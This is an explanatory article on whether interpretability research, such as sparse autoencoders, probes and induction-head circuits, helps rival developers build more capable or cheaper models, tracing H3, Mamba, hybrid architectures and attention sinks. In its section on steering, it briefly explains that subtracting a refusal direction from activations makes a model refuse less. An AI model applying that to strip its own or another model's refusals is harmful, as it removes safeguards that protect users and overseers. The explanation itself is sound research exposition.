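# Whether interpretability tools give competing AI developers more capable models

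## What interpretability tools are and what would count as capability leakage

Interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal computation. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, which an automatic training process adjusts. The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have billions of parameters. Developers design the training process, but nobody writes the procedure the model learns, so developers usually cannot say how a model arrives at a particular answer. Interpretability researchers try to find out, often for safety reasons. For example, testing a model's outputs can reveal a dangerous skill but cannot rule one out.

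AI companies publish much of their interpretability research, and their competitors can read it. Whether this puts the publisher at a disadvantage depends on whether tools that explain a model also help someone build a better one. One view is that understanding a system helps people improve it. Another is that AI has so far progressed without such understanding, so competitors have little need for an explanation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits, says that human understanding of a model's mechanisms is not necessary for its capabilities, but lists faster running, better training data and more efficient architectures among the possible benefits of that understanding.

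### Activations, features and circuits

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text in a stack of layers. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it then computes a vector (a list of numbers) called an activation for each token. *RAVEL* (Huang et al., 2024) studies activations of 4,096 numbers each in Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta with seven billion parameters.

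A layer does not replace the vector that it receives. It reads the vector, computes something and adds the result, so that a running total passes up through the stack. Researchers call this total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update for layer ℓ in a form that comes to this, leaving out some rescaling steps:

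h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

The attention part consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head computes how much weight to give the other tokens in view and copies information from them. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each token's vector separately, and appears to recall many of the facts the model uses. Heads and MLPs all add their outputs to the token's vector, so the activation at any layer equals the starting vector plus everything added since. A researcher can therefore isolate one head's contribution, delete it and see how the model's output changes.

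The individual numbers in an activation rarely correspond to single concepts. Researchers have repeatedly found that neurons, the units that compute one number each, can respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Concepts stored along these directions overlap slightly, which does little harm if few of them are present at any one token.

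On this view, a feature is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a recognisable concept or behaviour. If d is a unit vector in that direction, d·h measures roughly how strongly the concept is present in the activation h, and changing h along d should change what the model does. This is a working approximation, and Barez and colleagues cite a fair amount of evidence that some concepts have curved or multidimensional shapes that no single direction captures.

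Features describe what the model represents. A circuit is a set of connected components, such as attention heads, MLPs or features, that together carry out an identifiable operation. The best-known example contains the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a model holds far more features than dimensions, somebody has to find them. The most popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on a large collection of activations while the model itself stays fixed. The SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a long list z of feature strengths, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list:

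z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and ReLU turns every negative number into zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first part of the loss is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second is the sum of all the feature strengths times a constant λ, and it pushes most of them to zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used this loss on language models including the tiny Pythia-70M. A count of the active features would be a more natural penalty, but it doesn't change when the strengths change slightly, so it gives training no slope to follow. Researchers also usually fix the length of each decoder column at one. Otherwise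 the SAE could lower the penalty without using fewer features, by making every strength tiny and every column long.

In a made-up example, the token "Ctrl" in "Press Ctrl and C to copy" has an activation of only four numbers, h = (2.10, 3.06, 4.08, 1.10). The SAE has a dictionary of five features, one more than h has dimensions. Its encoder takes the dot product of h with each feature's direction, subtracts 0.1 from each result and sets anything negative to zero.

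| Feature | Direction d | d·h | Strength z |
|---|---|---|---|
| keyboard key | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2.10 | 2.0 |
| step-by-step instructions | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5.10 | 5.0 |
| abbreviation | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1.10 | 1.0 |
| colour word | (0, 0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.00 | 0 |
| end of sentence | (−0.8, 0, 0, 0.6) | −1.02 | 0 |

Three features are active. With a decoder offset of zero, the decoder adds two units of "keyboard key", five of "step-by-step instructions" and one of "abbreviation", which gives ĥ = (2, 3, 4, 1). The squared error is 0.03. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, so the loss is 0.83. The rebuilt vector is slightly too short, which also happens in real SAEs trained with this penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes one remedy, developed at OpenAI, which is to drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths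 for each activation.

The SAE produces only numbered directions. To give a feature a name like those in the table, a person or, now often, another language model reads the passages where the feature is strongest and describes what they have in common. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) had GPT-5 mini do this for all 36,864 features of an SAE on the small open model SmolLM2, using the 16 strongest passages for each. The five names above have rough counterparts there, including a feature that responds to keyboard keys and shortcuts such as Ctrl and Alt and another that responds to the ends of sentences.

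SAEs lose some of the information in a model's activations. Gao and colleagues put an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, so that the model ran on the SAE's reconstructions of its activations instead of the originals. According to Sharkey and colleagues, this reduced GPT-4's text prediction to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Inserting an SAE this way therefore doesn't improve a model. Any capability gain from SAEs would have to come from what people learn from the features or do with them.

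The dictionary may also be unnecessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide. If this finding holds widely, anyone who has a model's weights already has a usable set of features, because the neurons are part of the model, and a published SAE saves them less work than it seems to.

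### Probes and steering

A researcher who already knows which property to look for can train a probe instead of using a dictionary. A probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. The most common kind computes p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and p is the estimated probability that the property is present. To build a probe for false statements, the researcher runs the model on statements labelled true or false, records the activations at one layer, and fits w and b. Probes take little compute to train and run. An accurate probe shows that the activation contains the information, but not that the model uses it.

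Steering changes the activation while the model runs:

h' = h + αd

Here d is a feature direction and α sets the strength; a negative α suppresses the feature. In the "Ctrl" example, adding three units of "keyboard key" changes the activation from (2.10, 3.06, 4.08, 1.10) to (5.10, 3.06, 4.08, 1.10), and the later layers use the new values. The model's parameters don't change. The direction can be a column of an SAE's decoder or the w of a probe. A popular method instead takes the average activation over prompts that the model refuses and subtracts the average over similar prompts that it answers. Adding the resulting direction makes the model refuse more often, and subtracting it has the opposite effect. Barez and colleagues call such methods brittle because a direction that works for one model, task or kind of text may fail on another.

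### What a developer can share

"Publishing interpretability research" can mean releasing several things, which are not equally useful to a competitor. Gao and colleagues released a method, findings about how SAEs behave as they grow, and code. They trained SAEs on both GPT-4 and open-source models, but announced the release of only those for open-source models.

An idea or finding takes no effort to copy, and it applies to any model that works in the same way, though how many models do is an open question. Barez and colleagues judge that similar attention patterns, features and circuits recur across models. They consider the evidence that different models settle on the same internal representations weaker, and recent studies have found it fragile. This suggests that findings about mechanisms are more likely to apply to other models than anything tied to the exact directions in one model's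 representations.

Code saves a competitor engineering time. It runs on any model whose activations the competitor can read, and that includes the competitor's own.

Trained tools (a finished SAE, a probe, a steering vector) fit one model. They are of no direct use without that model's weights, and Barez and colleagues note that an SAE or probe works less well even on another checkpoint, a copy saved at a different point in the same training run. An SAE for a closed model would therefore do little for an outsider. An SAE for an open-weight model could be more useful, because other companies build products on those weights. Examples include Gemma Scope for Google's Gemma 2, Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen-Scope for the Qwen models. Using these SAEs also saves companies significant training costs because, according to Sharkey and colleagues, an SAE typically has more parameters than the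 model layer it explains.

The training recipe specifies which data, layer and features to use, at what stage and with what weight. It is the closest thing to a finished capability, and a developer can withhold it while publishing the result. Barez and colleagues give an example from safety. Anyone can download OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which are much harder to fine-tune than comparable models, but OpenAI has not fully disclosed the training procedure behind this safeguard.

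### When a gain counts as leakage

A capability gain is better task performance, lower cost for the same performance, or a product function the model previously lacked. Capability leakage is a capability gain a rival gets from work another developer shared for safety reasons.

The worry about capability leakage predates SAEs and extends beyond interpretability. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) discusses "capability externalities" and gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and also made models perform better. The paper distinguishes shared safety work that advances the whole frontier of AI from shared safety work that helps a rival catch up with the leader. A technique that halves everyone's running costs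 advances the frontier but may not change the ranking. A finished SAE for an open-weight model could help rivals catch up if the companies that build on the model are mostly the ones behind.

Four questions help in judging a claim of leakage. The most basic is whether the rival used the interpretability result. A citation is weak evidence, because papers cite a lot of work that didn't influence them, and a competent team may reach the same idea alone. The evidence is stronger if the builders say the result was their reason for a design choice. The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* concerns such a case, an architecture that drew on work on induction heads.

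Publication leaks capability only if the tool also beats simpler methods. Rivals can already use prompting, ordinary fine-tuning and classifiers that read only the text. If one of these gives the same improvement, the rival would have had it anyway. Interpretability papers have often left this comparison out. Sharkey and colleagues report the complaint that the field grades its tools "on their own curve", and they judged in January 2025 that interpretability-based methods did not outperform black-box ones (methods that ignore the model's internals). They add that methods that come close may soon outperform them. Some later results are also negative. In a 2026 experiment cited by Barez and colleagues, tools for reading activations did not help AI agents predict how a model would behave under changed conditions any better than reading the transcripts alone.

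To count as capability leakage, a gain must also hold in large models. Researchers often work on small models because they cost less, and Barez and colleagues say that people mainly test SAE methods on models of one or two billion parameters before scaling up. A small model may benefit from help that a larger one, trained on more data, does not need. Some of the field's clearest findings come from networks trained only on modular arithmetic, and nobody has yet shown that the numbers from those studies apply to training large language models.

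The last question is whether the result improved general ability or repaired one fault. Both count as gains, and a repaired fault can be worth money, but only an improvement in general ability changes how strong a competitor's model is overall. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, standardized the scores, and calculated the weighted combination on which the models differed most. This combined score accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models, and for 78% among 27 base models, which have had no chat training. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and the very small Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. A technique that improves general ability should raise a model's combined score, while one that stops a model from repeating itself, for example, should improve the relevant test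 and leave the other results about the same.

Ren and colleagues built the measure to check benchmarks labeled as safety benchmarks, and found that some of them correlate closely with general ability. MT-Bench, which scores how well a model's answers in conversation match human preferences, had a 79% correlation with the general score, higher than the 67.5% that the ability benchmarks averaged with one another. A developer's description of a technique as safety work is therefore poor evidence that the technique does not improve capability.

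## Circuit findings and new model architectures

The best-documented path from a circuit to a new model design starts with induction heads, which copy patterns from earlier in the text. Anthropic published its main study of them in March 2022, as safety research. That December, a group based mostly at Stanford released a language-model layer designed around the same copying ability, and companies now build large models with successors to that layer. It is hard to establish how much Anthropic's study contributed, because the designs also draw on decades of work on memory in neural networks.

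### The two-step copying algorithm

If a text mentions "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, "Potter" is a good guess for the next token. A single attention head can't make this guess alone. It chooses where to attend by comparing the current token with the content of each earlier token, and nothing in the content of "Potter" shows that "Harry" came before it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how transformers solve the problem with two heads in different layers:

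1. A "previous token head" copies information about each token into the position after it. The activation at "Potter" then also records that the token before it was "Harry".
2. The induction head, in a later layer, looks for positions where this record matches the current token. At the second "Harry" it finds "Potter" and copies it, which makes "Potter" a more likely prediction.

The same heads also continue repeated sequences of random tokens, so they are not relying on a memorised table of common phrases.

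Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads produce most in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to predict later text. They tracked 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's loss (its prediction error) at the 50th token and at the 500th. In every model with more than one layer, the difference jumped early in training, from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same short window. In one-layer models, where one head cannot use another's output, induction heads never formed and in-context learning stayed weak.

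Two things can appear together without one causing the other, so the team also intervened. When they removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning disappeared. In another experiment they changed the architecture. An attention head compares the current token with a vector for each earlier position, called a key. The team let each head mix the key at position j with the one before it:

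k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Here α is a learned number and σ again maps it into the range from 0 to 1. With these "smeared keys", each position's key already carries some information about the previous position, so a model no longer needs the previous token head. One-layer models with smeared keys developed in-context learning, and deeper ones developed it earlier in training. The experiment was meant to test an explanation, but the paper also published a small, working change to the transformer.

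The evidence is weaker for large models. The team studied models of up to 13 billion parameters but ran no removal experiments on the full-scale ones, and it described its case there as mainly correlational. Correlational evidence is still enough to help a designer, who can see that good language models copy from their context and try to add that ability to a design that lacks it.

### A recall test for models without attention

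Designers were looking for alternatives because attention is expensive. Each token's heads compare it with every earlier token, so the work for a text of n tokens grows with n². State space models (SSMs) avoid the comparisons by keeping a running summary of fixed size, called the state. At step i, an SSM layer takes the input u_i, updates the state x_i and produces the output y_i:

x_i = A x_(i−1) + B u_i

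y_i = C x_i + D u_i

A, B, C and D are learned matrices. A rule like this, which computes each state from the last one, is called a recurrence. In the SSMs of 2022, the matrices were the same at every step, so each output was a weighted sum of earlier inputs with fixed weights (a convolution). This made training faster, because the fast Fourier transform can compute all n outputs in about n log n operations. These models did very well on audio and time series but lagged behind transformers on text.

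In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) tried to find the reason. They cited Olsson and colleagues' argument that copying accounts for most in-context learning, and based two small tests on it. In the induction test, a special marker appears somewhere in a sequence of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model must produce the token that followed its first appearance. In the associative recall test, the model reads letter-number pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then one of the letters, and must give that letter's number. Fu and colleagues trained two-layer models on each test, using attention, two existing SSMs (S4D and Gated State Spaces) and their new layer, H3. The table's last column comes from separate 12-layer language models with about 125 million parameters.

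| Layer | Induction test (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

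Fu and colleagues inferred from the failures of the older SSMs that these models could not remember the token that came after a particular event or compare tokens at different positions.

### The shift and the multiplication

H3 adds one operation for each. As in attention, the layer first computes a query Q, a key K and a value V from each token's vector. It then combines them with two SSMs:

output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag( SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V )

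Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. In SSM_shift, the matrix A moves every entry of the state down one place, so that [a, b, c] becomes [0, a, b]. The state therefore holds the last few inputs in order, and the layer can use the value of K from one token ago. In SSM_diag, A has entries only on its diagonal. If these entries equal one, the state is a running total that doesn't decay.

A simplified version of the paper's construction shows how this produces recall. For the sequence "a 2 c 4 a", the correct answer is 2, and this part of the layer deals only with the letter "a".

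| | a | 2 | c | 4 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K: is this token "a"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shifted K: was the previous token "a"? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| V: the token's number, if any | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Shifted K × V | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Running total | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Q: is this token "a"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output: Q × running total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Like the previous token head, the shift brings the information that the last token was "a" to the position of the 2. The first multiplication uses that information to store the 2 in memory but not the 4. The second outputs the 2 when "a" appears again.

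H3 differs from an induction head mainly in how it stores earlier tokens. Attention keeps all of them available to search later, whereas H3 has to store a pair as it goes past, in a state of fixed size. The paper's construction gives each of four letters its own part of the layer, but ordinary text contains far more than four things that a reader might need to look up.

### What H3 gained

On web text, H3 closed almost 90% of the gap between the better of the older SSMs and the transformer. The recall tests were a useful but imperfect guide to language modelling, because Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both tests but slightly better on text.

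A pure H3 model was still weak at practical tasks. With 125 million parameters, it averaged 40.4 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, against 50.8 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. Fu and colleagues got their best results from hybrids, in which two layers use attention and the rest use H3. The small hybrid reached a perplexity of 19.6 on web text, better than the transformer's 20.6. At 2.7 billion parameters, the hybrid averaged 56.8 on SuperGLUE and GPT-Neo averaged 54.6.

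Another comparison in the same experiment weakens the case for the circuit-inspired part. Fu and colleagues also built a hybrid from Gated State Spaces and two attention layers. It reached a perplexity of 19.8, although Gated State Spaces alone barely beats random guessing on the induction test. With two attention layers handling recall, H3's extra machinery improved perplexity by only 0.2. Today's large models in this family are also hybrids, so that 0.2 difference is probably a better measure of the idea's value than the gap between the pure models.

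In theory, SSMs need far less computation than attention on long texts. For a text of 8,192 tokens, n² is about 67 million and n log₂ n about 106,000. For 131,072 tokens, the figures are 17 billion and 2.2 million. These formulas leave out constant factors and the computation in the rest of the network, so real savings are much smaller. Fu and colleagues measured a hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generating 1,240 tokens per second after prompts of 1,536 tokens, compared with 520 for a transformer of similar size. SSMs were already more efficient before H3, so research on induction heads at most helped to make an efficient layer good enough at text to be worth using.

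How much interpretability helped depends on where H3's parts came from. Fu and colleagues write that mechanistic studies of transformers "informed the design of H3" and the choice of tests. They credit the associative recall task to a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others on fast weights, a form of short-term memory for neural networks. H3's queries, keys, values and multiplications come from linear attention, which approximates attention with less computation, and resemble the gates in recurrent networks of the 1990s.

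H3's shift has the most direct link to Anthropic. *Mamba-3 Part 1*, a 2026 post on the website of H3 co-author Tri Dao, describes the shift as inspired by Anthropic's smeared-key experiment. The post also traces the idea to the "token shift" in RWKV-4, a recurrent language model.

### From H3 to Hyena and Mamba

Hyena, released in 2023, keeps H3's overall structure but replaces the main SSM with a long convolution whose weights come from a small neural network. Its acknowledgements, which *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* quotes, thank "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers" and cite Olsson and colleagues among others. The credit is sincere but vague, because it doesn't connect any part of Hyena to a finding. The builders' stated goal was to handle extremely long sequences. In the post *The Safari of Deep Signal Processing*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues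 (2023) present Hyena as part of a wider search for models that can do this, and mention Anthropic's new 100,000-token model as another development. Dan Fu, the first author of the H3 paper, co-wrote the post, so H3 and Hyena don't count as two independent cases of builders turning to interpretability.

H3 had also made less progress on the recall problem than its scores suggested. Hazy Research's *Zoology (Blogpost 1)* (2023), from the Stanford lab that had worked on H3, compared attention with Hyena, H3 and RWKV on recalling information from earlier in the prompt. An attention model with 70 million parameters beat a model of the newer type with 1.4 billion. H3 could handle a 20-token test with a handful of pairs, but real text requires much more. The lab found this gap by checking models' outputs, without needing to look at circuits. It also noted that associative recall has a long history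 in machine learning.

The 2024 Mechanistic Architecture Design study turned such tests into a standard procedure. It scored candidate layers on small artificial tasks, including recall and compression, and used the scores to choose which hybrid architectures to train at larger scale. Despite the word "mechanistic", these tasks test behaviour, so someone using them has to know that recall matters but doesn't have to analyse a network's internals.

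Mamba made a bigger change. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, saw the fixed matrices of earlier SSMs as their main weakness, because a layer that treats every token by the same rule cannot decide what to keep. In Mamba, several of the SSM's parameters depend on the current token. Gu and Dao call this selection. In the simplest case, the update becomes

x_i = (1 − g_i) x_(i−1) + g_i u_i

where g_i is a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the current input. When g_i is near 0, the layer ignores the token and keeps its memory. When g_i is near 1, it overwrites the memory with the token.

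Gu and Dao used two tasks to motivate selection. The first was the induction task, which they took from Olsson and colleagues and set up much as the H3 paper had. They trained two-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens and tested them on longer ones. Mamba still solved the task perfectly at about a million tokens, while no other method worked beyond twice the training length. The second task was selective copying, in which a model has to reproduce certain tokens and skip the random amounts of filler between them. It is a variant of a much older memory test for recurrent networks.

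On the selective copying task, H3 scored 57.0% and a Hyena layer in the same structure scored 30.1%. A plain SSM with selection and none of H3's multiplications scored 97.0%, and Mamba scored 99.8%. Gu and Dao argue that H3's multiplications are not enough because they act within one position and can't change how information moves along the sequence. Selection, Mamba's main advance, thus replaced much of H3's solution, and Gu and Dao note that its formula is the same as that of a gate in an older recurrent network. Mamba kept a test from the induction-head work and, through H3, the shift, in the form of a short convolution that mixes each token with the few before it.

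Mamba was also the first of these models to do well on language without any attention. With 2.8 billion parameters, it averaged 63.3% on a set of standard tests, ahead of Pythia transformers with 2.8 billion parameters (59.1%) and 6.9 billion (61.7%). It generated text about five times as fast as a transformer of similar size. Much of that depended on GPU programming. Selection rules out the convolution shortcut, so Gu and Dao wrote an algorithm that computes the recurrence in the chip's fastest memory.

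### Gated DeltaNet and the short convolution

Another widely used layer, Gated DeltaNet, descends from a different line. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, trace it through linear attention to "fast-weight programmers", networks that write keys and values into a temporary memory. The memory is a matrix S. Linear attention adds each new pair to it, so old and new values for the same key pile up. Gated DeltaNet uses the delta rule, which first checks what the memory already returns for the key k_i and then writes only a correction:

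S_i = α_i S_(i−1) + β_i (v_i − α_i S_(i−1) k_i) k_iᵀ

The value v_i is what the memory should return from now on, α_i controls how fast old content fades, and β_i sets the size of the correction. If a meeting in a text is moved from Monday to Thursday, the layer can replace Monday with Thursday instead of storing a blend of the two.

This account does not depend on induction heads, but Gated DeltaNet does use a short convolution, as Mamba does. *Mamba-3 Part 1* calls this convolution a core component of most strong linear models (those whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text) and says that H3 and RWKV-4 were the first recurrent designs to use versions of it. The convolution is the part of H3 that most clearly links an interpretability experiment to current designs.

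The short convolution's value is now easier to judge because Mamba-3 omits it. In a test with 440 million parameters, Lahoti and colleagues measured a perplexity of 15.72 for Mamba-3 and 15.85 when they put the convolution back. Two other changes had made it unnecessary: a learned offset in the recurrence, and a new update rule that adds a weighted share of the previous token's input to the current token's. With neither change, perplexity was 16.68, about 6% higher than Mamba-3's. That difference gives a rough idea of how much this kind of mixing helps a small model, although the offset may help in other ways too.

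The new update rule looks a lot like Anthropic's smeared keys, since both take a learned weighted mix of the current position and the one before. But Lahoti and colleagues derived theirs from a textbook method for approximating integrals, and *Mamba-3 Part 1* credits all three of the model's main innovations to control theory and earlier work on SSMs. This suggests people can reach the idea without studying a transformer's circuits. It isn't a clean test, though, because by 2026 researchers working on these models already knew that mixing in the previous token helps.

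### Hybrids in production

Companies have since adopted these layers. Lahoti and colleagues report that large hybrid models with layers such as Mamba-2 (a successor to Mamba that trains faster) and Gated DeltaNet perform as well as pure transformers and are much more efficient. Hybrid models from 2025 include Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS and NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, which use Mamba-2, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, which use Gated DeltaNet or a variant of it. The developers of the leading closed models don't publish their architectures, so outsiders can't tell whether those models are also hybrids.

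The savings grow with the length of the text. Lahoti and colleagues timed models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters as they processed a batch of prompts and generated answers of the same length. With prompts and answers of 512 tokens each, a Llama transformer took 4.45 seconds and Mamba-2 took 4.66. At 16,384 tokens each, the transformer took 976 seconds and Mamba-2 took 149. Developers who sell long conversations or AI agents have a reason to want this speedup.

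These models keep some attention layers because recall is still a problem. On SWDE, a test of extracting information from semi-structured text, Lahoti and colleagues' transformer with 1.5 billion parameters scored 48.9 and a pure Mamba-2 model scored 30.7. A hybrid with one attention layer for every five Mamba-2 layers scored 58.2. Lahoti and colleagues predict that linear layers will mostly appear in such hybrids from now on. So the industry has dealt with the weakness that the induction test exposed mainly by putting attention back. Fu and colleagues tried this in 2022, and they note that earlier work on Gated State Spaces had done the same.

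### The forum exchange about H3

Magdalena Wache's *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* describes H3 as the first real example of a danger that had seemed mostly theoretical. Wache thought this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art, and expected H3 and Hyena to have little effect on the pace of AI. But Wache worried that if understanding a model had led to one new design, it could lead to better ones. Wache considered this a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research, but also wrote that secrecy would have major downsides and that alignment probably depends on such research. The post leaves open whether to publish it.

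A commenter replying in the same thread disputed how much could be learned from H3. Developers had credited interpretability with earlier advances, but as far as the commenter knew, none had contributed to state-of-the-art models or lasted as models grew. The commenter still did not conclude that researchers should publish everything. So few advances last that each failure is only weak evidence that interpretability doesn't help, and a single success could matter a great deal.

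Later commercial deployments count partly against both Wache's forecast and the reply to it. The forecast holds for H3 and Hyena, and so far for models with no attention. It was too cautious about the wider family, since hybrids with Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet now match transformers at large scale. The reply was right that H3 had not reached the state of the art, but its broader point, that such advances don't last, looks weaker now. The short convolution has lasted for several years and has reached large commercial models, and a page on an H3 author's site links its origin to an Anthropic experiment. Several of the companies that use it compete with Anthropic. This is capability leakage by the definition in the previous section, though the idea passed through several rounds of university research first and Anthropic's paper was not its only source.

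Anthropic might not have prevented this by withholding the induction-head paper. Another commenter in the thread argued that if there are many ways to achieve something, one more may not help much, and that applies here. There were several ways to improve recall in recurrent models. RWKV-4 had its token shift, the associative recall test had existed since 2016, Mamba's selection came from older gates, and Gated DeltaNet's memory came from fast weights. Without the paper, designers would probably have arrived at similar hybrids somewhat later. The paper may have contributed mainly by persuading a capable group in 2022 to focus on recall. Such guidance can save a field months, but it leaves little trace in the finished design, and no experiment has measured how much time it saved here.

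## Findings about model internals that cut running costs

A finding about a model's internals can also make an ordinary transformer cheaper to run. Three findings have done so: attention heads put spare attention on the first few tokens of a text, only some heads fetch information from far back in the text, and a few activation values are many times larger than the rest. OpenAI and Alibaba have released models with design changes that address the first finding, and Alibaba has done the same for the third. But most of the researchers involved wanted to save memory or stabilise training, and few used anything published by a safety team.

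### What a long text costs in memory

Attention compares each new token with all earlier ones, so serving software keeps the earlier tokens' keys and values in memory instead of recomputing them. This store, called the KV cache, grows with every token. Many recent models shrink it by sharing one set of keys and values, called a key-value head, among several attention heads.

Take a model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer, 128 numbers in each key or value, and 2 bytes per number. Each token adds

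2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes = 128 KiB

where the first 2 counts the key and the value. A text of 131,072 tokens therefore needs 16 GiB. Llama 3 8B has these dimensions, and its weights take up about 15 GiB at the same precision, so one long conversation needs as much memory as the model itself. All users can share the weights, but each of them needs a separate cache.

### Attention sinks

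An attention head turns its scores s into weights with the softmax function:

weight of token i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n))

An attention head's weights always sum to one, so the head must put that weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that it goes to the first few tokens, whatever they are. In Llama 2 7B, this happens in every layer above the first two. The researchers named these tokens attention sinks and suggested that the first tokens take this role because every later token can attend to them.

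The finding explained why models fail when developers limit the cache in the obvious way, by keeping only the most recent tokens. With the latest 1,024 tokens of a book in its cache, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158. When the team kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity fell to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position matters much more than their content.

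For example, suppose a head gives the first token a score of 5 and three other tokens a score of 0 each. The first token gets 98% of the weight and the others get 0.7% each. If the software deletes the first token, the others get 33% each, about fifty times as much as before, and the head adds a large amount of irrelevant material to the activation.

The team's method, StreamingLLM, keeps the four sink tokens and a window of recent ones. It needs no retraining, and perplexity stayed stable over texts of four million tokens. StreamingLLM generated tokens up to 22.2 times as fast as a method that recomputes the whole window for every new token, but that baseline is very slow, so a typical service would save less. NVIDIA and Hugging Face added the method to TensorRT-LLM and Transformers, their widely used software packages for running models.

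With StreamingLLM, the model loses everything between the sinks and the window. In a later test by some of the same researchers, Llama 3 70B solved 47.9% of a set of programming problems with its full cache and 5.6% with StreamingLLM at half the cache size.

Developers have since built sinks into the models themselves. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned number b in each head's softmax:

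weight of token i = e^(s_i) / (e^b + e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n))

The extra term absorbs spare attention weight, so a head can ignore every token. This suits gpt-oss because half of its layers attend only to the latest 128 tokens, and the first token soon drops out of their range. OpenAI compares the term to attention sinks and to "off-by-one attention", an earlier proposal that fixes b at zero, but its description of the architecture includes no measurement of the benefit. The best available evidence is a small experiment in the StreamingLLM paper. Xiao and colleagues trained two models of 160 million parameters, one with a learned sink token at the start of every training text. That model needed only the sink and recent tokens to reach a perplexity of 18.01, while the ordinary one needed several early tokens to reach 18.05. Their benchmark scores were similar. A learned sink thus seems to do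 almost no harm to performance, and it makes short windows safe to use.

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen team instead multiply each head's output by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the current token. A head with nothing to contribute can close its gate, so it doesn't need a sink. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gate cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. It also improved perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76 and the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 58.8 to 60.8. The gate does not lower running costs, but it improves the model while adding less than 2% to running time. The largest gain came on long texts. After the team extended smaller models to handle 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on a retrieval test and the ordinary one scored 31.7.

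Removing the attention sink probably accounts for only part of the improvement. When Qiu and colleagues gated the values instead of the head's output, the first token still received about 30% of the attention, but the drop in perplexity, to 5.82, was more than three quarters of the full improvement. They attribute much of the benefit to the gate's non-linearity, which lets each head compute more complicated functions.

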